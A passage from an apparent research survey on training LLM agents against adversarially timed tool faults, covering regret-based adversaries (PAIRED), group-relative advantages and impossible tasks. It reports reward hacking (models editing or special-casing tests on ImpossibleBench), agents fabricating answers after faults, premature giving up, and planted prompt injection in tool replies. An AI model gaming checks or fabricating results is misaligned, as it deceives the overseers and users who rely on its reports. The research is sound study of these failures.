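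*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Its adversary jams the signals from a controller to a simulated machine. The adversary earns reward at each step for making the machine less stable, gets a bonus if the machine crashes, and loses a little reward for jamming. Against a conventional controller, it struck at the first possible moment in every episode when the machine was a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. When the machine was a small drone, it typically waited one clock tick.

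These machines are unstable, so a small early disturbance grows by itself. Because the adversary is also rewarded at every step, it has little reason to wait. It could still learn to wait when that helped. In one episode against a controller that sent signals less often, the adversary held back for about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell after 0.56 seconds. A simple rule that jammed continuously took 0.64 seconds to make the pole fall.

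Early strikes also work better for an attacker who wants to take over a tool-using agent. *ToolHazard* (2026) planted malicious instructions in tool replies and compared the earliest possible position with later ones, and the earliest was consistently the most successful. This attacker needs the agent to keep working after the strike, whereas an adversary rewarded for failure only needs it to stop making progress.

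In *Less is More* (2024), an adversary attacks self-driving software and receives a reward of one for a collision and zero otherwise, which is closer to the second premise. It struck only about three times per episode, in roughly 10% of the time steps, even when the limit allowed many more strikes. This result doesn't show when an adversary tends to strike.

None of these adversaries timed tool faults against an agent with an all-or-nothing reward. The prediction that an adversary would strike late in that case is based on the argument and on calculations like the one for the booking.

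Some evidence suggests that late faults are also harder for language models to recover from, apart from any shortage of calls. *AndroidFlux* (2026) took 312 episodes in which a phone-operating agent had made a mistake and let the agent retry from just before the mistake. Retrying helped by 8.76 percentage points when the mistake had come early and by 3.41 points when it had come late. The gap remained among tasks of similar length. *AndroidFlux* suggests that a late mistake follows a long history, which a retry does little to correct. If injected faults behave like the agent's own mistakes, an adversary would gain from striking late even where recovery is possible.

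### Do real faults gather at commit points?

If real tools failed mostly late or at commit points, an adversary that strikes there would at least give the agent realistic practice. The available measurements don't show whether real tools fail this way, because they mostly group failures by type or tool rather than by when they happened.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, collected 177,700 tool replies from nine benchmarks and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families. They then injected errors from these families into training at random moments. Their data make the faults' content realistic but don't show when to inject them.

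In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, 11.0% of terminal commands failed, compared with 5.2% of queries to a database of company filings and 0.3% of file operations. Faults therefore cluster by tool, and would be more common late in a task only if agents used the less reliable tools more at that stage.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026) is more relevant to commit points because it reports separately on tools that change lasting state or send messages. These tools made up only 6.7% of calls. All of their failures were errors in the running tool, whereas most failures of file operations were caused by missing files or paths. This breakdown covers only the causes of failure, so it doesn't show that these tools fail more often than others.

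Session resets are probably the fault most likely to come late without an adversary, because a login that lasts for a fixed time is more likely to expire near the end of a long episode than near the start. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, studied the error messages of 150 widely used tool servers. Of 67 instructions for dealing with credential errors, 62 were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or open a web page, which an agent limited to the server's own tools can't do.

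For such an agent, an expired login may cause failure at any step, even with many calls left. When Xu and Wu changed the message to name a login tool on the server, agents recovered from expired credentials in 84% of cases. Unlike the reset in the booking, an expired login doesn't necessarily undo earlier work, so the damage may not grow with each step.

The agents' own errors tend to start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to the error that caused them. In one collection of runs, the median position of that error was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. A log that records only when a failure becomes visible would make such errors seem to happen late.

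Many natural errors are also recoverable. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working in browsers and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, but didn't always go on to complete the task.

Even if real faults turn out to cluster late in future logs, that would justify including late faults in training only about as often as they occur in use. A minimax adversary's reward doesn't depend on matching that frequency, so once it finds that a reset at step 4 always ruins the booking, it can't earn more by trying anything else.

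## What an unrecoverable fault does to training

Once a fault has made a task impossible, every attempt fails, however well the agent responds. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so such a task gives it nothing to compare. At best, the developer wastes some computing time, but under some common training designs the task does further harm.

### A group in which every attempt fails

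The score that group-relative training gives an attempt is called its advantage. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for language models, uses the standard formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts at the task, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Above-average attempts get a positive advantage, and the further an attempt's advantage is from zero, the more weight it has in the model's update.

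If the reward is one for success and zero for failure, the advantage depends only on how many attempts succeed. The table uses groups of 16, as *DAPO* does.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success among fifteen failures has a strong effect on the model, so even rare recoveries are useful. But when all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

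If the agent succeeds with probability p, all 16 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 0.003 at a success rate of 30%, 0.44 at 5%, and 1 if the task is impossible. Larger groups help with hard tasks. With the 64 attempts that Chen and colleagues used, the probability falls to 0.04 at a 5% success rate, but it stays at 1 for an impossible task.

*TopoCurate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training agents to use tools: a task gives almost no signal if every attempt ends the same way, whatever the agent does. The paper therefore favours tasks in which some decision separates success from failure. In one example, an agent has to check whether a shop order has shipped before changing it, and an agent that ignores the answer fails irreversibly. A recoverable fault can create the same kind of decision, such as whether to check the ledger after a payment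 timeout.

Partial credit can restore some differences in reward between failed attempts. *Bench2Robust* gives a failed attempt up to 0.3 points, in proportion to the share of required actions it completed. Without this partial credit, 38% of its training tasks would have had no variation in reward.

On an impossible task, however, partial credit can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the ticketing tool in the flight booking fails permanently. Under the *Bench2Robust* formula, an agent that stops after holding the seat has completed three of the six steps and scores 0.15, while an agent that goes on to charge the card for a ticket it can't issue scores 0.20.

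### Discarding the useless groups

*DAPO* mainly addresses the opposite case, maths problems that had become so easy that all 16 answers were right. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every group that is all successes or all failures and generates new groups until the batch is full. Adding this to the method's other techniques raised the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42% to 50%.

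The filter prevents useless updates, but training still wastes computation, because the model has to make all 16 attempts before anyone knows that they all failed. If each group of bookings has one session reset at a random step, the same step for all 16 attempts, half of the groups are impossible. To fill a batch of 512 groups, the size in *DAPO*, the developer then has to run about 1,024 groups and throw away more than 8,000 attempts. If an adversary resets every session at step 4, the batch never fills and training stops.

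*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling doesn't have to slow training, since the time to generate a batch depends mostly on its few longest answers. In its experiment, dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner. The argument is weaker for agents, because failed attempts at an impossible task may be the longest. The database agent in Huang and Lim's example made more than 90 calls after its task had probably become hopeless.

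Other results for dynamic sampling are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it required substantially more resources for each training step and held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

The filter also can't separate hard tasks from impossible ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that hard but solvable tasks often produce only failures in a group of fixed size. The filter then discards them, and training concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder tasks more attempts. With injected faults, this could backfire, because an impossible task would look like the hardest one and get the most attempts. Repeated failures don't show whether a fault is unrecoverable, so the developer needs to determine that another way.

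### Scoring clean and faulted attempts together

In the cases so far, every attempt in a group faced the same fault, but developers often mix attempts with and without faults to keep the agent good at ordinary tasks. *Bench2Robust* uses 16 attempts at each task, eight without faults and eight with injected faults, and calculates the advantages over all 16 together.

Suppose the reward is all-or-nothing, all eight clean attempts succeed, and every fault is unrecoverable. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each clean attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each faulted attempt gets −1, whatever the agent did after the fault. An agent that checks the ledger gets the same penalty as one that charges the card five times.

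This follows from arithmetic on the design, and *Bench2Robust* does not report it as a finding. Its trained agent became better at handling faults, though most of its training episodes were solvable.

The penalty for whatever the agent tried after the fault also grows as the agent gets better at the ordinary task. Each faulted attempt gets −0.58 if four of the eight clean attempts succeed, and −1 if all eight do.

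Calls made before the fault appear in both halves of the group, so the upward and downward pushes on their probability roughly balance. Repairs appear only in the faulted half, where every push is downwards. Over a very large number of attempts, these pushes would also cancel out, because a penalty that is the same for every choice can't favour one over another. But with only eight attempts, each update makes the repairs that the agent happened to try less likely. A group in which every attempt failed would not have changed the model, but this one adds noise to the repair behaviour that the faults are meant to teach.

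The cancellation can also fail when attempts differ in length. Standard group-relative training averages over the tokens, or word fragments, within each attempt before it averages across attempts. If a short attempt and a long one both have an advantage of −1, each token of the short one therefore receives a larger penalty. Training would then discourage an agent more strongly for seeing that the booking is lost and stopping after two calls than for trying until it runs out of calls.

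*DAPO* found a related effect in maths training. Averaging the loss within each answer penalised bad patterns in long answers too weakly, and answers grew unhealthily long. *DAPO* therefore weights every token in the group equally, which should remove most of this bias against stopping.

Partial credit helps only a little. Suppose the eight clean attempts score 1, four faulted attempts score 0, and four faulted attempts complete half of the required actions and score 0.15. The advantages of the faulted attempts are −1.15 and −0.83. The difference gives the agent some information about which attempts went further, but training still discourages all eight.

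Calculating advantages separately for clean and faulted attempts avoids the problem. If every faulted attempt fails, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the group wastes compute but does not harm training. Chen and colleagues separate the attempts this way in NoisyAgent to stop either kind from dominating training.

Unrecoverable faults could still stop NoisyAgent from increasing the noise, because it does so only when the success rate with noise is within five percentage points of the rate without it. Suppose a tenth of the noisy attempts are impossible to complete and the agent succeeds in 80% of clean attempts. Even an agent that handles every other fault perfectly would succeed in only 72% of noisy attempts, so the gap would stay at eight points and the noise would never increase.

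### When only cheating earns a reward

Every attempt at an impossible task gets the same reward only if the checker is perfect. If an agent can fool the checker, only dishonest attempts can earn a reward.

Suppose the agent fools the checker in 1% of its attempts at an impossible task. About 15% of groups of 16 attempts will then contain at least one cheating attempt. Dynamic sampling discards the other 85%, in which every attempt failed, so the agent trains on impossible tasks only when at least one attempt cheated. A lone cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.87. Unlike the uniform penalty above, this advantage favors cheating over the other attempts and doesn't cancel out over many attempts, so the agent learns to cheat.

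How often agents would cheat depends on the model and the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this for programming by taking tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version changed the expected result of a single test, and another added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any attempt that passed had cheated.

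On SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with a single changed test and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, which has smaller, self-contained problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with a single changed test. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often a function had run, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

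These results show that capable agents can cheat often, and a faulty reward could reinforce that cheating. They don't show that impossible tasks in training make cheating more common, because these 2025 models had already finished training. Repeated failure also seems to encourage cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let the models submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, the average cheating rate with conflicting tests rose from 33% to 38%.

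Protecting the checker by hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. A stateful tool environment would have a comparable weakness if a booking agent had permission to edit the reservation table, because the agent could set the status to "confirmed" without buying a ticket.

Agents that answer questions can also make up a result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault and compared the final answers with the truth. Across four agents and 2,100 attempts with a planned fault, between 6% and 26% of each agent's attempts ended in a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported. One agent received only half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead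 of $48,750.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data that looks normal | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Most fabricated answers occurred because agents accepted bad data without noticing anything wrong. When a fault was lasting and visible, agents that retried the failing call at least three times fabricated answers in only 7.0% of attempts and honestly reported failure in 82.2%.

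Kaynar and colleagues tested finished agents and did not train any. Every task had another route to the right answer, so the faults were not designed to be unrecoverable. The danger for training is that a checker reading only the final answer may accept a plausible invented one. If the fault has removed every honest route, the group of attempts contains no honestly obtained right answer to compete with it.

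A developer could reduce this risk by checking answers against the tools' replies. Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model to supervise the agents and code to test whether the values in an answer appeared in any tool output. Together, these measures cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. But the code check wouldn't catch an agent that repeats a false reply. To catch that, the checker needs the true data behind the reply.

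### Should agents practise stopping?

A good argument for keeping some impossible episodes is that real tools sometimes fail for good, and an agent should then stop, say what it has done and ask for help. If every fault in training is recoverable, an agent that stops always fails a task it could have completed. It could then learn to keep trying when it should stop, perhaps by working around the lack of a permission it was never supposed to have.

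Impossible episodes alone don't teach an agent to stop. If only completed tasks earn a reward, the agent gets zero whether it stops or keeps trying. For it to learn to prefer stopping, stopping has to earn more than continuing.

*Bench2Robust* includes impossible episodes but doesn't reward the agent for stopping. It blocks every route to completing the task for the whole episode, so the developer knows the task is impossible. The correct response is to escalate, which means handing the task to a person. Training starts without such episodes, and they make up 10% of the mix in the fourth of five phases and 25% in the last.

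Two other parts of the design encourage this. During training, the prompt tells the agent to hand over only after it has tried retries and alternatives. The reward falls if an agent repeats an identical call three times, and drops to zero at four. An agent that stops can therefore keep partial credit that an agent stuck in a loop would lose.

The agent escalated in 23.7% of episodes before impossible episodes were introduced and in 33.3% in later phases. *Bench2Robust* uses this rise only to check the progress of training, because the overall rate doesn't show whether the agent stopped in the right episodes. If a quarter of the later episodes were impossible, the agent could have reached 33.3% by escalating in 62% of those and still in 23.7% of the solvable ones. It could also have reached that rate by escalating in a third of both kinds, without telling them apart. The training schedule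 makes the second case less likely, since the agent had to escalate in more than half of the impossible episodes before moving to the last phase.

*Bench2Robust* does not reward stopping, because doing so might teach agents to give up too soon. Let u be the share of impossible episodes, a the reward for stopping in one of them, and q the agent's chance of success in a solvable episode. An agent that stops at every fault earns u × a on average, while one that always keeps trying earns (1 − u) × q. Stopping at every fault therefore earns more when u × a is greater than (1 − u) × q.

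When a quarter of the episodes are impossible and stopping correctly earns a full point, an agent that always stops averages 0.25 per episode, even though stopping earns nothing in solvable episodes. *Bench2Robust* trained a small model that initially completed about 20% of tasks with faults. At that rate, always trying averages only 0.15, so giving up immediately is the better policy.

The best policy, which can earn both kinds of reward, is to try the available repairs first and stop only if they fail. But stopping at once takes no skill, so an agent may learn it first, and it may then be hard to unlearn. If the agent stops immediately in every attempt at a solvable task, all the attempts score zero, and the advantage formula produces no signal in favor of trying repairs.

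### Advice that made agents give up

Agents can easily stop too soon, as an experiment with prompts shows. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested agents in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. An agent had to read some files, check the existing issues, create a new issue, write a report and verify the result. When it tried to finish with something missing, it received a message and one more turn.

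The neutral message told the agent it could keep or revise its answer. The advice listed the unfinished steps, gave rules for retrying and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." Gupta compared the two conditions in matched pairs with the same task, software and fault.

The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 percentage points. Of 216 pairs, only the advised agent succeeded in two, and only the agent with the neutral message succeeded in 20. All 20 losses involved temporary rate limits, which block changes for one or five seconds. In each case, the advised agent still had six tools available, called none of them and reported that the task was incomplete.

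The advice, which included an instruction to report an incomplete task, made no clear difference for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. In a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, it lowered success by 7.91 points, with all the losses during bursts of server errors. The instruction is an obvious possible cause, but Gupta couldn't separate its effect from the rest of the message. The tasks also came from only three families of incidents, so the result may not hold for other work.

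By contrast, better information helped in later experiments, where Gupta gave agents advice on the next step and records of what had happened, including the identifiers of issues they had created without receiving a reply. With this information, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 when it received a neutral message.

Giving models an explicit way to stop can also help. Zhong and colleagues let models end an impossible programming task by flagging it for a person. On tasks with conflicting tests, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

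The two results differ partly because the obstacles differed. Anyone who reads both the instructions and the tests can see a contradiction between them, but a rate limit and a permanent block can both start with a refused call. After a refused call, the agent has to find out whether waiting will help before it can know whether to stop.

### Mixing in labelled impossible episodes

These results support including a few impossible episodes if the developer labels them and handles them separately from ordinary faults. The developer should base the label on how the fault works, as when *Bench2Robust* blocks every route, rather than on a group of failed attempts.

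A developer who wants to reward stopping can give every attempt in a group the same unrecoverable fault and reward those that stop and report accurately. The advantages are then based on a comparison between good stopping and useless persistence. The checker should compare the report with the actual state. After a failed booking, for example, an accurate report might tell the employee that the card was charged but no ticket exists, while a vague apology would leave them unaware of the charge.

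The reward for stopping also has to be small enough, or the impossible episodes rare enough, that giving up at every fault earns less than always trying. In the notation above, u × a must stay below (1 − u) × q. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of solvable episodes. If a quarter of episodes are impossible, the reward for stopping must be less than 0.6. If only a tenth are impossible, even a full point is safe by this test, because always stopping earns 0.10 and always trying earns 0.18.

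The agent must also be able to recognise that the task is impossible. If it can't find out whether a payment went through, a reward for stopping may only teach it to guess. But if the first error message always shows whether the task is impossible, the agent may just learn to stop when it sees certain words. A better exercise pairs two episodes that begin with the same refusal, so the agent has to wait or check before it decides whether to stop. In one, the tool works again after five seconds. In the other, a second tool confirms that an administrator has withdrawn the permission.

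A developer can then measure how often the agent stops in impossible episodes and in solvable ones. It is progress if the agent stops more often in impossible episodes. If it starts stopping more often in solvable ones, the share of impossible episodes or the reward for stopping may be too high.

The developer has to keep control of the share of impossible episodes, because a minimax adversary would push it towards 100%. The agent's best policy would then be to stop at every fault, and the agent would have almost no solvable episodes to learn anything else from.

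## Rewarding the adversary for regret instead of failure

A minimax adversary earns as much from a fault that nobody could repair as from one that the agent handled badly. Regret distinguishes the two. It is the best score that any policy could achieve under a fault schedule minus the score that the agent achieves under it:

Regret(π, σ) = max U(π′, σ) − U(π, σ)

Here σ is the fault schedule, π is the agent's policy, U is the average score, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. With an all-or-nothing reward, both terms are zero if the schedule makes the task impossible, so regret is zero. Regret is also zero if the agent does as well as any policy could. An adversary rewarded for regret therefore gains only from schedules under which a better policy would succeed more often.

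The idea comes from decision theory. Dennis and colleagues match each way of choosing training environments to an older rule for deciding under ignorance. Random choice corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, minimax training to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and their own method, PAIRED, to Leonard Savage's rule of minimising worst-case regret.

### Three fault schedules compared

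In most tasks nobody knows the best achievable score. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. The minimax reward is the protagonist's failure rate, and the regret reward is the antagonist's success rate minus the protagonist's. Suppose the two agents complete the flight booking at the following rates.

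| Fault schedule | Antagonist succeeds | Protagonist succeeds | Minimax reward | Regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early timeout | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Session reset at step 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Session reset at step 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary picks the reset at step 6, after which every attempt fails. The regret adversary picks the reset at step 3, from which the agent can still recover if it wastes no calls. The protagonist manages this 30% of the time, so training has both successes and failures to compare.

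The regret adversary's choice changes as the protagonist improves. Once the protagonist recovers from the reset at step 3 in 85% of attempts, that schedule earns the adversary only 0.05, and the early timeout becomes the better choice. The reset at step 6 never earns the adversary any reward.

The antagonist doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. A flawless agent would always recover from the reset at step 3, so the true regret is 0.7 instead of the table's 0.6, but the ranking of the schedules is the same.

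### How PAIRED trains three learners

PAIRED starts with three untrained learners: the adversary, the protagonist and the antagonist. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The adversary chooses the settings of an environment, such as where the walls of a maze go.
2. The protagonist makes several attempts in that environment.
3. The antagonist makes several attempts in the same environment.
4. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
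5. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The adversary and the antagonist earn the regret, and the protagonist earns minus the regret.

The antagonist is allied with the adversary. The adversary is rewarded only when the antagonist succeeds, so it has an incentive to keep the environment solvable.

Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's best score because this made the adversary's reward less noisy. Using the best score also brings the estimate closer to what is achievable. After the reset at step 3, an antagonist with a 90% success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, so the estimate averages about 0.7, which matches the true regret. If the task is impossible, the best score is still zero, however many attempts the antagonist makes.

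The protagonist and antagonist don't need to be rewarded for regret. The protagonist can't control the antagonist's score, so subtracting that score from the protagonist's reward mainly adds noise. When Dennis and colleagues gave both agents the ordinary maze reward instead, the agents learned to solve more complex mazes. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes PAIRED with only the adversary rewarded for regret. In group-relative training, rewarding the protagonist for regret or for the task makes no difference if the developer subtracts the same antagonist score from every attempt in a group, because the advantage formula removes any constant shared by the group.

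Agents get a higher reward in the maze for reaching the goal sooner. So among mazes that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest, which the antagonist finishes fastest. Difficulty should therefore rise gradually. The booking's all-or-nothing reward doesn't favor easier faults this way, but a developer could change that with a small bonus for unused calls.

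### What the theorems promise

Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy chosen to minimise worst-case regret will succeed wherever success is possible, under two assumptions. The first is that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that scores within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The second is that some single policy succeeds in every solvable environment.

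If success scores one and failure scores zero, a policy that succeeds whenever success is possible has zero regret under every schedule. A policy that fails under one solvable schedule has a regret of one there, so it can't have the lowest worst-case regret.

Neither minimax nor random training has this property, as two small examples from the paper show. In both, only scores of 75 or more count as success. In the first, one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The minimax rule picks the first policy, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 and the other's is −1. In the second example, one policy scores 75 in all five environments, while each of five rivals scores 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. Whatever the mix of environments, at least one rival averages 80 or more, so training for the best average favours a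 policy that fails in one environment over the policy that succeeds in all five.

The booking's scores meet the theorem's condition on outcomes, but there may be no policy that succeeds whenever success is possible. For example, if a charge times out and the agent can't look it up, no single policy works under every schedule. The theorem doesn't cover the paper's own maze experiments because their reward breaks the condition on outcomes. Reaching the goal scores between 0.1 and nearly 1 and failing scores 0, so two successes can differ by nearly 0.9, while a success can score only 0.1 more than a failure.

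The other theorem connects this ideal policy to the training procedure. Suppose the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the adversary and antagonist also can't do better by changing together. Then the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret, because the adversary and antagonist act as one player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss.

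The condition about changing together matters. If neither agent can recover from a reset at step 3, the adversary gains nothing by choosing that reset, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to recover from a fault that never occurs. Both could gain by changing together. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak.

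Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the paper reports some evidence that cooperation between the adversary and antagonist helps. In two variants, whichever agent was doing best at the time became the antagonist, so the adversary had no fixed partner. Agents trained this way solved less complex mazes than those trained with standard PAIRED.

### Results in mazes

In the maze experiments, the adversary built mazes inside a 13-by-13-tile square. It placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time. It could see the whole map, while the agents saw only a five-by-five-tile area.

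Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with two alternatives. Minimax used the same kind of adversary but had no antagonist, and the random version placed the agent, goal and walls at random. They trained agents with five random seeds per method, then gave each agent ten trials in unseen mazes designed by people. The two most maze-like were called Labyrinth and Maze.

| Training method | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
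|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random environments | 0% | 0% |

The mazes generated during training help explain the gap. PAIRED's adversary first built mazes with few walls and short routes to the goal, then gradually lengthened the routes. Agents trained with minimax never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random mazes did.

Each percentage comes from 50 trials of five training runs, so the figures are rough. Even PAIRED's agents failed most of the time, and later methods have outperformed it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that adversaries trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce too little variety, and that methods that generate many random mazes and replay the most useful ones generally do better.

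The comparison with minimax is the most relevant to tool faults because the two adversaries differed only in their reward. But the adversary finished each maze before the agents entered it, so the experiments did not test timing. A wall is also a simpler obstacle than a lost reply.

### From walls to fault schedules

PAIRED's mathematics does allow for timing. Dennis and colleagues let the environment's parameters change at every time step, and the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and that step's parameters.

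A fault schedule fits this description. The parameter can be "no fault", "timeout", "session reset" or "lost acknowledgement" at each of the booking's nine calls, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible schedules. False replies also fit, as long as the state includes the last reply the agent received.

Rewarding regret can fail at the start of training, when the adversary chooses at random. Dennis and colleagues tried a second way of building mazes, in which the adversary went through the tiles in order and decided what to put on each. Agents trained this way solved mazes with routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary made mostly impossible mazes, so the agents couldn't learn and regret stayed at zero. If regret is always zero, the adversary can't learn which choices would increase it.

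An untrained fault adversary could easily have the same problem. The agent needs six undisturbed calls in a row among its nine to complete a booking. If the adversary resets the session on half of all calls, about 96% of bookings are impossible. If it resets the session on 5% of calls, only about 15% are impossible. A developer should therefore start the adversary with a strong preference for leaving calls alone.

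### Running both agents under the same faults

Regret compares two agents, so both have to face the same faults. This is difficult when the adversary acts during the episode and can see what the agent is doing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED with an adversary that changed the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot moved.

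Training didn't work. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, pushing the protagonist noticeably harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how. The agents may have begun to move through different states, so that the current state revealed which agent was acting. This couldn't happen in the published hopper experiment, because the adversary saw only the time step and both agents received the same torques.

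In the booking example, an adversary that recognised which agent it was facing could leave the antagonist alone and reset the protagonist's session at step 6. The antagonist would succeed and the protagonist would fail, so the measured regret would be 1.0, higher than for any schedule in the table above. The adversary would again be choosing a fault that no agent could repair. Two language models would probably be easy to tell apart, for instance by how they word their search queries or order their calls.

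The simplest protection is to fix the schedule before either agent starts. If the schedule uses call numbers, such as "reset on the third call", an agent that makes one extra call meets the fault at a different step of the task. Attaching faults to events, as Li's sandbox does, avoids this. For example, "lose the reply to the first charge" affects both agents at the same step, however many calls they made before it.

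If the adversary has to react to the agent, the developer can let it watch only the protagonist, record the faults it chooses, and replay them for the antagonist. The adversary then can't select different faults for the two agents. But it could still earn regret from an unrecoverable fault if both agents start from the beginning of the task.

Suppose the protagonist wastes one call, and the adversary resets the session on the seventh call, when the protagonist tries to send the confirmation. The two remaining calls are too few to recover, so the booking is lost. An antagonist that wastes no calls finishes on its sixth, before the reset. The measured regret is 1.0 because the antagonist completed the booking under the same fault schedule, even though the protagonist could not have recovered once the fault struck. This episode may teach the protagonist to waste fewer calls, but it gives the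 protagonist no practice in recovery.

To measure whether the protagonist could have recovered, the developer has to start both agents from a snapshot taken just before the fault. The antagonist then starts with the protagonist's conversation, unfinished booking and three remaining calls. It also fails, so the adversary earns nothing. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the tools' state, or the antagonist's payment would appear in the protagonist's ledger.

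This approach takes a lot of computing. With eight attempts per agent, each fault the adversary tries requires 16 attempts, only eight of which train the agent the developer wants. The developer also has to train the antagonist, which is a second language model.

Mead and colleagues' method, DEGen, does not need the second agent. It builds each part of a maze only when the agent first sees it. It estimates regret from the agent's own predictions of its future score, and sets the estimate to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. Because DEGen builds the maze as the agent moves, it can reward the generator for individual choices instead of once for the whole maze. A fault adversary could benefit from the same approach, which would make it clearer which of several faults had caused the trouble.

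DEGen did about as well as the replay methods on small, plain mazes. It beat them when some mazes required the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door, and its lead grew as the mazes became larger. Training DEGen took about four times as long.

### The nearest work with language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work that trains a language-model agent against an adversary that times tool faults and is rewarded for the agent's regret. Some systems train agents on tool faults without using regret, and others use regret to choose tasks for language models but don't inject faults.

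Among the systems that include faults, *Bench2Robust* uses a scripted sequence of phases. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) simulates tool errors inside the training loop, so that training tracks the agent's current mistakes. Neither has an adversary that searches for damaging moments to introduce a fault.

*GenEnv* (2025) trains a model to generate tasks for an agent and rewards it when the agent's success rate is close to a target. This also discourages impossible tasks. With a target of 50%, such a generator would pick the reset at step 3 from the three schedules above, since the protagonist's 30% success rate is closest. But a success rate doesn't measure whether the agent could do better. An agent with no way to check whether a timed-out payment went through can guess correctly in 50% of attempts, which matches the target even though the true regret is zero.

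Work on language models has used regret mainly to choose problems. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) sets up a minimax-regret game between a model that writes prompts and a model that answers them. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret for reasoning problems from one model's own attempts. The estimate is the score of the model's best attempt, one for a success and zero for a failure, minus its success rate. Three successes in 16 attempts give 1 − 3/16 = 0.81, and no successes give zero. The best attempt replaces the antagonist and requires no extra computation. *Frontier Learning* uses these estimates to decide which difficulty settings to practise and vary. On one task the trained model scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines.

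The closest system is *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which applies regret to agents in stateful tool environments. One language model acts as both designer and agent. The designer writes a hint and a complete environment in code, with simulated tools, a stored state for them to modify, three to five user instructions, and checks on the result. The agent then attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the regret is the difference between the two average scores. If the agent fails even with the hint, the designer gets no reward for regret.

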